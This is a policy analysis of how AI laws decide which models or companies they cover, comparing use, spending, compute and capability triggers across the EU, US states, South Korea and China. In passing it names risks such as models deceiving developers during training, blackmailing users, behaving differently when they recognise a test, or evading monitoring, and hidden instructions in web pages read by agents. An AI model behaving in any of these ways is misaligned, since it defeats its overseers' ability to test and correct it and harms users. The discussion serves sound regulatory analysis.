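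California's privacy regulations on automated decisions start on the same day but apply more narrowly. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they apply only if the technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making, and only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue. Suppose a recruiter reads every application alongside a software ranking, understands how to interpret the ranking and has the authority to depart from it. California's regulations would not cover the software, but Colorado's law would if the ranking affected who was hired. Colorado's law also has no exemption for small organisations. The two states cover nearly the same fields, so most of the difference in their reach comes from how much influence a machine must have on a decision.

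### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, combines a use trigger with a compute trigger. "High-impact" AI means systems that may significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed areas, including energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, hiring, loan screening and transport. A business must assess in advance whether its system is high-impact, and it can ask the science ministry for confirmation. Duties for these systems include risk management, explanation and human supervision.

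Separate safety duties apply to very large models, for which the Act's implementing decree sets a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The developer of such a model must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life, whatever its customers do with it. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, have a different use trigger, which is offering the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio, video or other content. They do not cover a company or university that develops or uses the same technology without offering it to that public. A service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities.

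The Chinese trigger thus depends on a system's audience, not on how serious its decisions are. It covers a chatbot that tells jokes to the public but not a bank's internal lending model. Once a service is covered, though, some duties concern how the developer made the model, including whether it obtained the training data lawfully, so a rule triggered by use can also regulate development.

### Do use-based laws cover too much?

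Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that use-based laws can be more burdensome than rules on models because they reach so many people and activities. Their example is House Bill 1709, which the Texas legislature considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk management plans and impact assessments for AI that made decisions with a "material impact" on a consumer's access to services or opportunities, or on the terms on which these were offered. At least a dozen states have considered bills with the same basic framework.

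The word "decision" caused the difficulty because it included smaller choices made on the way to a final one. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a small business that advertises a job on social media. The platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement, and employment counts as high-risk, so the employer would plausibly have to write both documents. An employer that used a language model to help draft the job description might have to do the same. A court might refuse to read the bill so literally, but a business could not rely on that. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that companies would respond by leaving decisions about AI to senior managers, even though new general technologies usually spread through experiments by ordinary staff.

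The example needs some correction because, according to its source, the bill's duties on users applied only to companies too large to count as small businesses under the federal definition. It works better with a medium-sized employer. Texas also abandoned this approach and instead passed House Bill 149, which took effect in January 2026 and mostly forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to cause listed harms, such as unlawful discrimination.

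Legislators can also write exemptions that avoid the problem. Colorado's new law does not count advertising as a consequential decision, and its exemptions for drafting tools and minor uses would probably cover the job description. Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection is therefore strong against HB 1709 but weaker against use triggers in general.

Exempting the advertisement is also open to question. The EU's Annex III includes AI that places targeted job advertisements, because a person who never sees a vacancy cannot apply for it. In 2019 Facebook settled lawsuits brought by civil rights groups, agreeing among other things to stop letting employers target job advertisements by age or sex. On this view, the use that Ball and Ramakrishnan treat as trivial is an early stage of the discrimination that the law is meant to prevent. A legislature has to decide how far back from the final decision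 its law should reach, and the EU and Colorado have decided differently.

Narrower wording still leaves disputes over borderline cases. Colorado's attorney general may write rules defining "materially influence", and an October 2026 draft presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if it concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it and the decision was consistent with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this confuses correlation with causation. A loan officer who studies the whole file and independently agrees with the software would trigger the presumption, and this will happen more often the more accurate the software is.

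The objection has some force, though a company can rebut the presumption with evidence such as an independent review of substantial information. One reason to put the burden on the company is that only the lender can readily show why its officer refused a loan. Another is that, without a presumption, any company could escape the law by having an employee approve each result. The statute expressly allows the attorney general to adopt presumptions on this point. Crenshaw also wants the rules to exclude tools that apply fixed cut-offs, since people chose the criteria in advance, but such a tool can settle an application without anyone reading it. At the same stage of the rulemaking, the privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

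### Dangers that arise before anyone uses the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan's other objection is harder to answer by redrafting the law. Some of the risks that most worry them, such as a model learning to deceive its developers, may arise during training. The people who later use the model will have little ability to detect or correct the problem, and regulating them makes little sense if the danger is that the model will blackmail or defraud them. Legislators would also have to predict the important uses of a technology whose abilities are still expanding.

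A use-based law can also place duties on developers. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must test it before selling it, and Colorado requires developers to tell deployers about known limitations and harmful uses. If a hospital or bank cannot lawfully use a model without evidence that it is reliable, its developer has a commercial reason to look for hidden faults during training. By Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, limits on use still help if a model is deceptive, because it can do less damage where it has no access to money, weapons or critical systems.

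These replies cover only part of the problem. Product tests may not reveal a fault that appears in rare circumstances, and a developer that sells a general-purpose chatbot may have no high-risk customers to satisfy. The duties also begin too late. Colorado's definition of a developer excludes those who build a system for internal purposes and do not make it available to others for consequential decisions. A thief could also steal a model before its first commercial use. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a use-based law could cover a laboratory that deployed its own model to trade on financial markets, but someone would have to anticipate that use and add it to the list of covered uses.

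The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Ball and Ramakrishnan write about the most advanced general systems and leave aside software that performs one task. They allow that impact assessments might be reasonable for a bank or an insurer that uses AI to decide loans or claims. Narayanan and Kapoor make their case mainly about misuse. A use trigger suits harms that arise in a known setting and affect an identifiable person. The EU and South Korea added a compute trigger for dangers that do not depend on a particular use.

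### Use triggers and the four firms

Firm C, the bank, is covered almost everywhere. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, and the bank cannot use the exemption for narrow tasks because its model profiles applicants. In Colorado, if the model's output materially influences the bank's decisions, the bank must from January 2027 tell applicants that it uses the model, explain refusals and offer human review where commercially reasonable. South Korea lists loan screening as a high-impact use. China's generative AI rules do not apply, because the model produces no content for the public. Neither the EU's entry on credit nor Colorado's law would cover a second model that the bank used only to detect fraud.

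Training large models does not by itself give Firms A and B duties under the European or Colorado use triggers. They would have duties if they marketed a model for hiring or lending. Firm B's $40 million in revenue does not affect whether these triggers apply. South Korea's compute threshold does not cover either firm because both models fall below it. If either firm offered a chatbot to the public in mainland China, the rules there would apply regardless of the model's size. But if Firm A kept its newest model private and used it only to speed up its own AI research, none of the use triggers described here would cover it.

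Whether Firm D is covered depends on what its product does. An application that ranks job candidates is high-risk in the EU and covered in Colorado if employers rely on the ranking, no matter how little further training the firm did. An application that writes product descriptions for online shops is neither, even if it uses the same open-weight model.

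## The case for covering companies

A company trigger depends on a fact about the firm, such as its research budget, so it would cover Firm A even if the firm kept its newest model private and used it only for its own research. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest argument for this approach in the same 2025 paper that criticises use-based laws. The frontier systems they discuss cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and only five to ten American firms produce them. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the duties should be, but describe a range from publishing safety information to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face.

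*Trust but Verify*, a report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026) on putting SB 53 into practice, says that Ball now works at OpenAI. Any company trigger aimed at frontier developers would cover OpenAI.

### Risks that belong to the organisation

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that some serious risks do not come from the features of any model. A developer might discover a training method so effective that a hostile government that stole it could build extremely powerful models of its own. A rule about how the developer handles its models would not require it to guard the method. Regulating dangerous algorithms directly would be difficult because legislators would struggle to describe them in advance, and the description might give secrets away. A developer might also fail to vet a new employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal body meant to prevent such failures.

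Other risks come from combining models with each other or with a company's other resources. Suppose a developer's most powerful model can act on its own for long periods but contains no dangerous information about biological weapons, while a much weaker model at the same company contains some. The two together could be far more dangerous than either alone, and a compute trigger might miss the weaker one. Hundreds of small models working in parallel may also be as dangerous as one large model. If a developer uses a model to trade on financial markets, the risk depends partly on the developer's trading strategies, staff and other software.

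Failures can also spread inside a company. A developer might use a model to help build the next one or to watch for intruders. If that model has learned to pursue aims the developer did not intend, the fault could affect everything the company builds afterwards.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks and insurers, which American law regulates largely as companies, with different requirements for firms of different sizes. Drug law instead starts with the individual product. A drug's maker usually cannot make it more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They think a widely used AI system is more like the bank's product because its safety depends on what the developer continues to do. People keep finding ways around the system's safeguards, and attackers can hide instructions in web pages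 that an AI agent will read.

This comparison is a stronger argument for continuing supervision than for a company trigger, because a law can also attach continuing duties to a model. The EU, for example, requires providers of systemic-risk models to maintain cybersecurity and report serious incidents. The comparison also fits open-weight models poorly, because a developer cannot monitor or correct copies that others have downloaded. The stolen training method is a better example for Ball and Ramakrishnan's case, since it may not belong to any particular model.

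### What counts as a new model

A law that requires a safety report for every new model has to define "new". Developers often make a model by training an existing one further, combining several, or connecting one to additional software. A broad definition would require a report after every small adjustment, while a narrow one could miss an important change, such as giving an old model much better tools.

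A law that covers companies does not need to define what counts as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered developer report at regular intervals whether it has found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it is training, storing or running, and how it looked for them. Between those reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. These duties would apply whether the developer called the result a new model, an update or a new product.

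Their second example is the "model spec", a document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. A law could require every publicly available model to have an up-to-date spec but let the developer decide whether to write one document for all its models or several.

Someone would still have to decide which capabilities and decisions are "major". Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this, but argue that this difficulty is inherent in the subject, whereas a model-based law adds another by making duties depend on where one model ends and the next begins. They are probably right about what a regulator needs to know. But a release date is easier to check than a "substantial" gain in capability, so a law might reasonably require reports on both.

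### A trigger based on spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statutory text would cover any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Covered research means work to develop or train advanced models on large and varied data, with the express or foreseeable aim of producing something that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks and adapt or reason about as well as a typical person. Because planned spending counts, a developer's duties could begin before it has spent the money.

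The figure of $1 billion is only an illustration. A legislature could choose another amount, count only spending on compute, or combine the two.

Supporters of covering companies based on their spending mainly argue that developers may change how they train models within a year, while the companies at the frontier and the size of their budgets change more slowly. Legislators who are not AI specialists can also follow budgets more easily than training methods. A high spending threshold would leave out start-ups and let a small agency concentrate on a few firms.

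The sample definition is less precise than a threshold based on the number of operations. It would probably exclude a carmaker's research on self-driving software, because the software performs one task, but research on a general-purpose household robot might be covered. Its comparison with human reasoning also resembles the definitions of AI that Schuett criticised. This vagueness may do little harm in practice, since few companies spend close to $1 billion a year on anything similar.

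Spending may also be less stable than the argument implies. If budgets keep growing, a fixed threshold will cover companies further and further behind the frontier, and a developer that finds a much cheaper method could reach the frontier while spending less than the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect legislators would have to revise the figure, though less often than a compute threshold. They also think courts and regulators could handle companies that split their spending among subsidiaries.

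A proposed California ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, uses several financial tests. An entity would meet its scale requirement by satisfying at least two of these conditions:

- a market valuation above $10 billion, with AI making up a substantial part of its value or operations
- more than $1 billion in capital raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year in spending on AI research and development
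- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI-enabled products

A company cannot easily escape such a test by changing one figure in its accounts. But a software firm that has never trained a large model could meet the valuation and revenue conditions by selling products built on other developers' models.

### Model triggers with company-wide duties

A legislature chooses a law's trigger and its duties separately, so it can use a model to identify a company and then regulate the company as a whole. In one version Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, the law would apply to any developer that had trained a model with 10^26 operations or with at least $100 million worth of compute. Its duties would cover the developer's security, staff vetting and governance, including activities unrelated to that model.

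This design gives legislators a numerical trigger, so they don't have to define frontier research. But the law doesn't cover a developer whose models all stay below the threshold, however risky its other work is. Ball and Ramakrishnan call the design "a sensible, intermediate step" towards a trigger based fully on the company.

The three American states with laws on frontier developers have all adopted something close to company-based coverage. California's SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general model using more than 10^26 operations, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. A "large frontier developer", which has heavier duties, must also have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

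According to a California State Assembly analysis, the legislature first set the revenue test at $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. It later raised the figure to $500 million in response to opposition, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53*. At about the same time, it removed models below the compute threshold from the bill.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used spending to determine which companies it covered. JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* reports that a "large developer" was one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. Universities doing academic research were exempt. The legislature then repealed that text and replaced it with a new article, which appears in the New York State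 Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the new version uses California's revenue test instead of the spending test.

New York's amended law replaced the spending test for large developers with a revenue test. A start-up that had spent $150 million on training frontier models but had little revenue would have been a large developer under the original law, but would not be one under the amended law. A retailer with $2 billion in revenue that trained a single model just above 10^26 operations would be a large developer only under the amended law, because the compute would cost about $70 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, which is below the original spending test. Spending on AI seems the better measure for a law about the dangers of developing AI, but revenue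 is easier to verify because companies already report it for other purposes.

The original version of New York's RAISE Act also covered some distilled models, if the compute cost more than $5 million, while California's SB 53 has no equivalent provision in its definition. The amended RAISE Act uses the same threshold as SB 53, 10^26 operations, and applies to developers that develop, deploy or operate such a model in New York, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.

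Illinois passed the third law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in 2026. It also uses thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three state laws as very similar, except that Illinois requires independent audits. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

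Many of these laws' duties concern the company as a whole. In Illinois, a large developer's safety framework must cover cybersecurity, internal governance and the risks of using frontier models internally, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, defines catastrophic risk to include harm from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, which can include harm from a model that has not been released. A&O Shearman's *California adopts landmark AI law* reports that large developers in California must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their internal assessments of catastrophic risk.

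The state laws still fall short of what Ball and Ramakrishnan want. Illinois requires a transparency report before a developer deploys a "new or substantially modified" frontier model, so the developer must still decide which changes are large enough to count. Illinois also counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves a frontier model, so the theft of a training method might not qualify until somebody used the method to build such a model.

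### The California bills of December 2026

California legislators introduced two bills on 7 December 2026 that would change both parts of this design. Assembly Bill 1, the ASSURE Act, would revise SB 53. It would lower the model threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the text of both bills. It would define a large frontier developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, according to the sponsor's summary, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). AB 1 would replace SB 53's revenue test with a spending test, the opposite of New York's change.

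Developers would have to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. The state would also assign evaluators to work inside large developers. These evaluators could examine a company's security, experiments and unreleased models, so this requirement fits better in a law that covers the company than in one that covers a single product.

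Senate Bill 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would cover far fewer companies and restrict them much more. It would apply to "very large frontier developers", companies that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous 12 months, counting compute and staff pay, and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. From April 2027, such a company could use only a limited share of its compute for frontier research. It would also have to wait a set period after last changing a frontier model before using that model to automate its research. The bill does not yet specify the share or the waiting period.

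A limit on the share of compute requires a company trigger, because the share is measured across the whole company. But the spending test also depends on the size of models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, point out that only research on models above 10^25 operations counts towards the $1 billion threshold. They support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they worry that companies could avoid the limit at little cost. A company that spends $3 billion a year on AI research, but only $900 million of it on models above 10^25 operations, would fall outside the bill.

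Lifland and colleagues expect better algorithms to make research with smaller models increasingly effective. They also fear that start-ups not subject to the restrictions could use a large developer's models for AI research, and that the results would get back to that developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording avoids the problem with small models because it counts all spending aimed at general systems, regardless of compute. A legislature that copied it would have to accept its vaguer definition of research.

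Both bills are at an early stage. California's legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027 (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). Congress could also intervene. A draft federal law would block for three years any state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), but nobody has formally introduced it.

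### If dangerous capabilities spread

Ball and Ramakrishnan regard underinclusion as perhaps the most worrying objection to their proposal. Models well behind the frontier might one day help many people make biological weapons, and a trigger of $1 billion a year would then miss most of the companies whose models could do serious harm. They concede that regulating the largest companies "may not be an adequate approach" in that situation, and that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate the remaining risks.

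Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a second set of rules for smaller firms that have the dangerous capability. This could work if the number of such firms were manageable, but they doubt it would stay manageable for long. They also consider having governments restrict who may possess or use powerful models, which would seriously limit personal liberty and might not work unless other countries did the same. They are more confident about investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure from attacks that use AI. The defenders would probably need frontier models, so the government would still have to decide how to regulate the companies that make them.

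They also argue that a company-based law would remain necessary because some dangers will appear first, or in their worst form, at the frontier. This is a good reply if the law is mainly meant to provide early warning. Regulators may learn from the largest developers this year what smaller firms will be able to do later, which would give them time to prepare. The reply is weaker if the law is meant to prevent a particular kind of attack. Strict duties on ten companies would do little to prevent an attack with a biological weapon if an eleventh company published a model that could help someone make one.

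SB 3261, an Illinois bill separate from the one that became law, includes a finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that further legislation may then be needed. AB 1's lower model threshold would cover some firms behind the frontier, but only those spending more than $100 million a year would have the heaviest duties. None of these triggers would cover a person who downloads a dangerous open-weight model and uses it without training anything.

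### Company triggers and the four firms

The main tests are as follows.

| Law or proposal | Training compute of at least one model | Company test for the heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, Illinois law | Above 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| AB 1 | Above 10^25 FLOP | Over $100 million a year on frontier research |
| SB 27 | Above 10^25 FLOP | Over $1 billion in 12 months on frontier research |
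| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording | None | Over $1 billion a year on covered research |

Firm A has billions of dollars in revenue, but its newest model took only 6 × 10^25 operations to train. SB 53 covers the firm only if it has trained or begun to train another model that passed 10^26. If it has, Firm A is a large frontier developer and must have a safety framework, but its newest model is still not a "frontier model", so duties that apply to each new frontier model would not apply to it. Two laboratories with the same revenue and equally capable new models could therefore have different duties because one once trained a larger model.

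Firm A's newest model alone would bring it under AB 1, almost certainly as a large developer. SB 27 would cover the firm if it spent more than $1 billion in a year on models above 10^25 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording would cover it at the same level of spending, whatever the size of its models.

Firm B falls outside all three current state laws because its only model took 2 × 10^25 operations. AB 1 would make it a frontier developer. Its revenue of $40 million doesn't determine whether it would also be a large one, since a start-up can spend far more than it earns. If it spent $120 million of its investors' money on frontier research in a year, it would be a large frontier developer with the heaviest duties under AB 1, though it would still be far below the $1 billion tests.

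None of these triggers covers Firm C. The bank may well have more than $500 million in revenue, but the revenue test applies only to companies that have trained a frontier model. Its spending on loan software would not count as covered research under Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording, because the software performs a single task.

Firm D is outside Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal and SB 27 unless it spends more than $1 billion a year on research, which is unlikely for a company that adapts somebody else's model. The three state laws do not cover it if the finished model, including the original training, took fewer than 10^26 operations. If the original model was already above that figure, coverage depends on whether adding a small amount of training counts as training the whole model.

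## The case for covering measured capabilities or named companies

A capability trigger covers models based on the dangerous things they can do, which training compute, uses and spending indicate only indirectly. If legislators fear that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the law covers only models that can give such help. Two laboratories with equally capable models would have the same duties, even if one had spent far less on training. A capability trigger could also cover a small, specialised model such as MegaSyn, the drug-discovery tool that proposed chemical weapons agents.

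In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Maldonado objects that compute thresholds can put models with identical capabilities under different rules. But a law that replaces these thresholds with measured capabilities has to state which capabilities count, who measures them and when.

### How the EU compares models with the frontier

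A capability test underlies the EU AI Act's compute threshold. Legally, a model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 3(64) defines these "high-impact capabilities" without a number, so the standard rises whenever the best models improve. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI in nearly the same way.

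A comparative definition stays current without amendment and keeps the class small, but it measures a model's rank rather than its danger. Suppose one of the best models of 2026 could help someone make a biological weapon. By 2028 it might have fallen too far behind newer models to belong in the class, although it would be just as dangerous. And if every model were harmless, the definition would still cover the best of them.

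The word "match" also leaves room for dispute, since a model may be weaker than its rivals at most tasks and stronger at one. Schuett and colleagues, writing about safety requirements, note that specific rules are easier and cheaper to enforce than broad principles but go out of date sooner. The same trade-off applies equally to definitions. The EU uses both, with a number for routine cases and a broad standard for disputed ones.

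### The Commission's power to designate a model

If the number misses a model, the European Commission can designate it as a systemic-risk model. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must take into account:

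- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or an indication of it such as cost, time or energy use
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union
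- the number of registered end users

Only the item on benchmarks and evaluations directly concerns how well a model performs. Much of the list, including compute, consists of proxies for performance. The items on reach address a different risk, that a model with unremarkable abilities could still do widespread damage if thousands of businesses depended on it and it failed.

The Act does not assign weights to these criteria, so a company cannot calculate in advance whether the Commission will designate its model. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new, detailed reasons. Designation works well for a few cases that the threshold misses, but it would be a slow way to cover a whole industry because the Commission has to examine each model.

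### An American definition that an agency would update

Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, to define frontier models by their capabilities. CAISI would consult companies, focus on capabilities relevant to the risks that frontier laws address, such as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, and update the definition regularly. Congress would have to respect legal limits on how much of a definition it can leave to an agency.

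The proposal specifies who should write the definition but names no capabilities or tests. Maldonado also wants the definition to identify both "today's technological frontier and tomorrow's greatest risks", the two aims that Toner and Fist distinguish. As smaller developers catch up, CAISI would eventually have to choose between a short list of the most advanced models and a complete list of the dangerous ones.

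### Tests and benchmark scores

The most direct measure is a dangerous-capability test. Evaluators might ask a model to find and exploit a software flaw, or check whether novices with access to it plan laboratory work better than novices without it. A legislature could then define the trigger for coverage by the harm it wants to prevent. But each test covers only one danger, which evaluators must have thought of beforehand.

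A composite index instead combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into one score. The research group Epoch AI publishes a widely used one, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with an uncertainty range of 151.54 to 158.38. If a law covered models scoring 155 or more, Gemini 3 Pro would be excluded based on the best estimate, but its true score could easily be above 155. The law would have to specify which figure to use. Using the top of the range would cover more harmless models but miss fewer dangerous ones.

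A fixed score would also become outdated. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. And because the index measures general ability, a specialised model for designing toxic molecules could score badly on it and still be dangerous.

### Pretraining loss

Another candidate is available earlier. Pretraining is the main training run, in which a language model learns to predict text, before reinforcement learning and other further training. Pretraining loss is the model's average prediction error at the end of that run:

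loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text that the developer kept out of training, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one quarter, its loss would be about 1.39. Researchers often use "perplexity", which is e raised to the power of the loss and would be 4 in this case. Lower values mean better predictions.

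In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's loss figures and argued that perplexity should help inform shared safety standards. He proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would commit not to cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone.

Pachocki's reasons would also appeal to a regulator. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the debate by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that he argued loss summarises broad ability in one number and does not reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks. Loss can also signal abilities that nobody has tested for, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

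Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan praised OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most important is that loss does not capture what a model learns from reinforcement learning. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, as reported by 机器之心.

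| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The first four models are OpenAI's and the last three are Anthropic's. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so losses can't be compared between the two groups. A rule covering OpenAI models with a loss of 0.89 or lower would have included GPT-4.5 but missed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. A regulator would have had to set the threshold between 0.902 and 0.904 to cover o3 but not GPT-4o, which scored 22 points lower.

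Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concludes loss indicates the least a model can probably do, but not the most. In the same post, Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so he does not offer compute as the alternative to loss.

The relationship between loss and capability also changes over time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Capability scores did not speed up by nearly as much, according to 机器之心. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, among open-weight reasoning models that predict text equally well, scores rise about half as fast as the best open-weight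 scores. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading closed models, but it suggests that any fixed loss trigger would miss increasingly capable models.

### How easily developers could manipulate each measure

The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that a developer can make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. It could change how it ends pretraining, or train the model for a somewhat different objective, and the finished product might be just as good. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing it, so its loss is infinite, yet the model could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to notice a trick that obvious but worry about subtler ones. Auditors would need to read the training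 code and data, and perhaps train the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities.

A composite index is harder to manipulate in this way because it measures skills that customers pay for. Kaplan argues that a developer who wanted a lower score would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. The same reasoning suggests that dangerous-capability tests are easier to manipulate, since few customers pay for a model's knowledge of pathogens. If a developer really removes that knowledge, the trigger has served its purpose, but the regulator has to determine whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden during testing.

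The third drawback is that a limit on loss could lead developers to use smaller pretrained models and more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent Claude models, misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most aware that it was being tested. That awareness is also a problem for capability triggers, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

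Pachocki and Kaplan both work for companies that such limits would bind, and both were discussing how to pace AI development, not which companies a law should cover. The difference matters because a developer can carry on if a limit misses its dangerous model, whereas a law can use several triggers to decide what it covers. A low loss could bring a model inside the perimeter, and a model with a high loss could still be covered by another trigger. Larsen and colleagues, who support Pachocki's proposal despite their criticisms, think a third party could fairly easily create a common dataset for measuring every company's loss.

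Kaplan would replace a single limit on loss with several measures: a capability score after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Only the capability score resembles a simple trigger.

### Testing comes late and may never happen

Supporters of compute thresholds point out that capability tests come too late to trigger protection against theft during training. A developer may also use a finished model internally for weeks before testing it. Forecasts help somewhat. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods of predicting AI agents' performance by checking their predictions against known results. Some methods predict performance directly from training compute or a model's release date, while others first predict a general measure of ability.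 A regulator that used compute-based forecasts to decide coverage before training would still be using a compute trigger, though indirectly.

The more serious objection is that a trigger based on test results gives developers a reason not to test. A company that never checks whether its model can help make a biological weapon has no result that would bring it under the law. Even a company acting in good faith might choose an easier test or stop testing once it had a reassuring result.

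The obvious remedy is to require testing, but then the law needs some other fact to determine who must test. That could be spending or compute, which Heim and Koessler propose as an initial filter. Government testers would face the same difficulty, because they would need to know which companies to visit and have a right to enter. The EU partly avoids the problem by presuming that a provider above 10^25 operations belongs in the class. A provider without test results stays in the class, so it has a reason to test. Providers below that level have less reason to do so.

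Outside evaluators could reduce a developer's freedom to choose convenient tests. According to 机器之心, Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access similar to employees'. These evaluators could examine unreleased models and decide for themselves what to test. But a legislature that required such evaluators would still need to decide which companies must admit them. A capability trigger therefore works best as a second stage, after a simpler trigger has identified the companies that must test.

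### The "precursor" traits in the superintelligence bill

A law can also name capabilities without specifying any test. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that can easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

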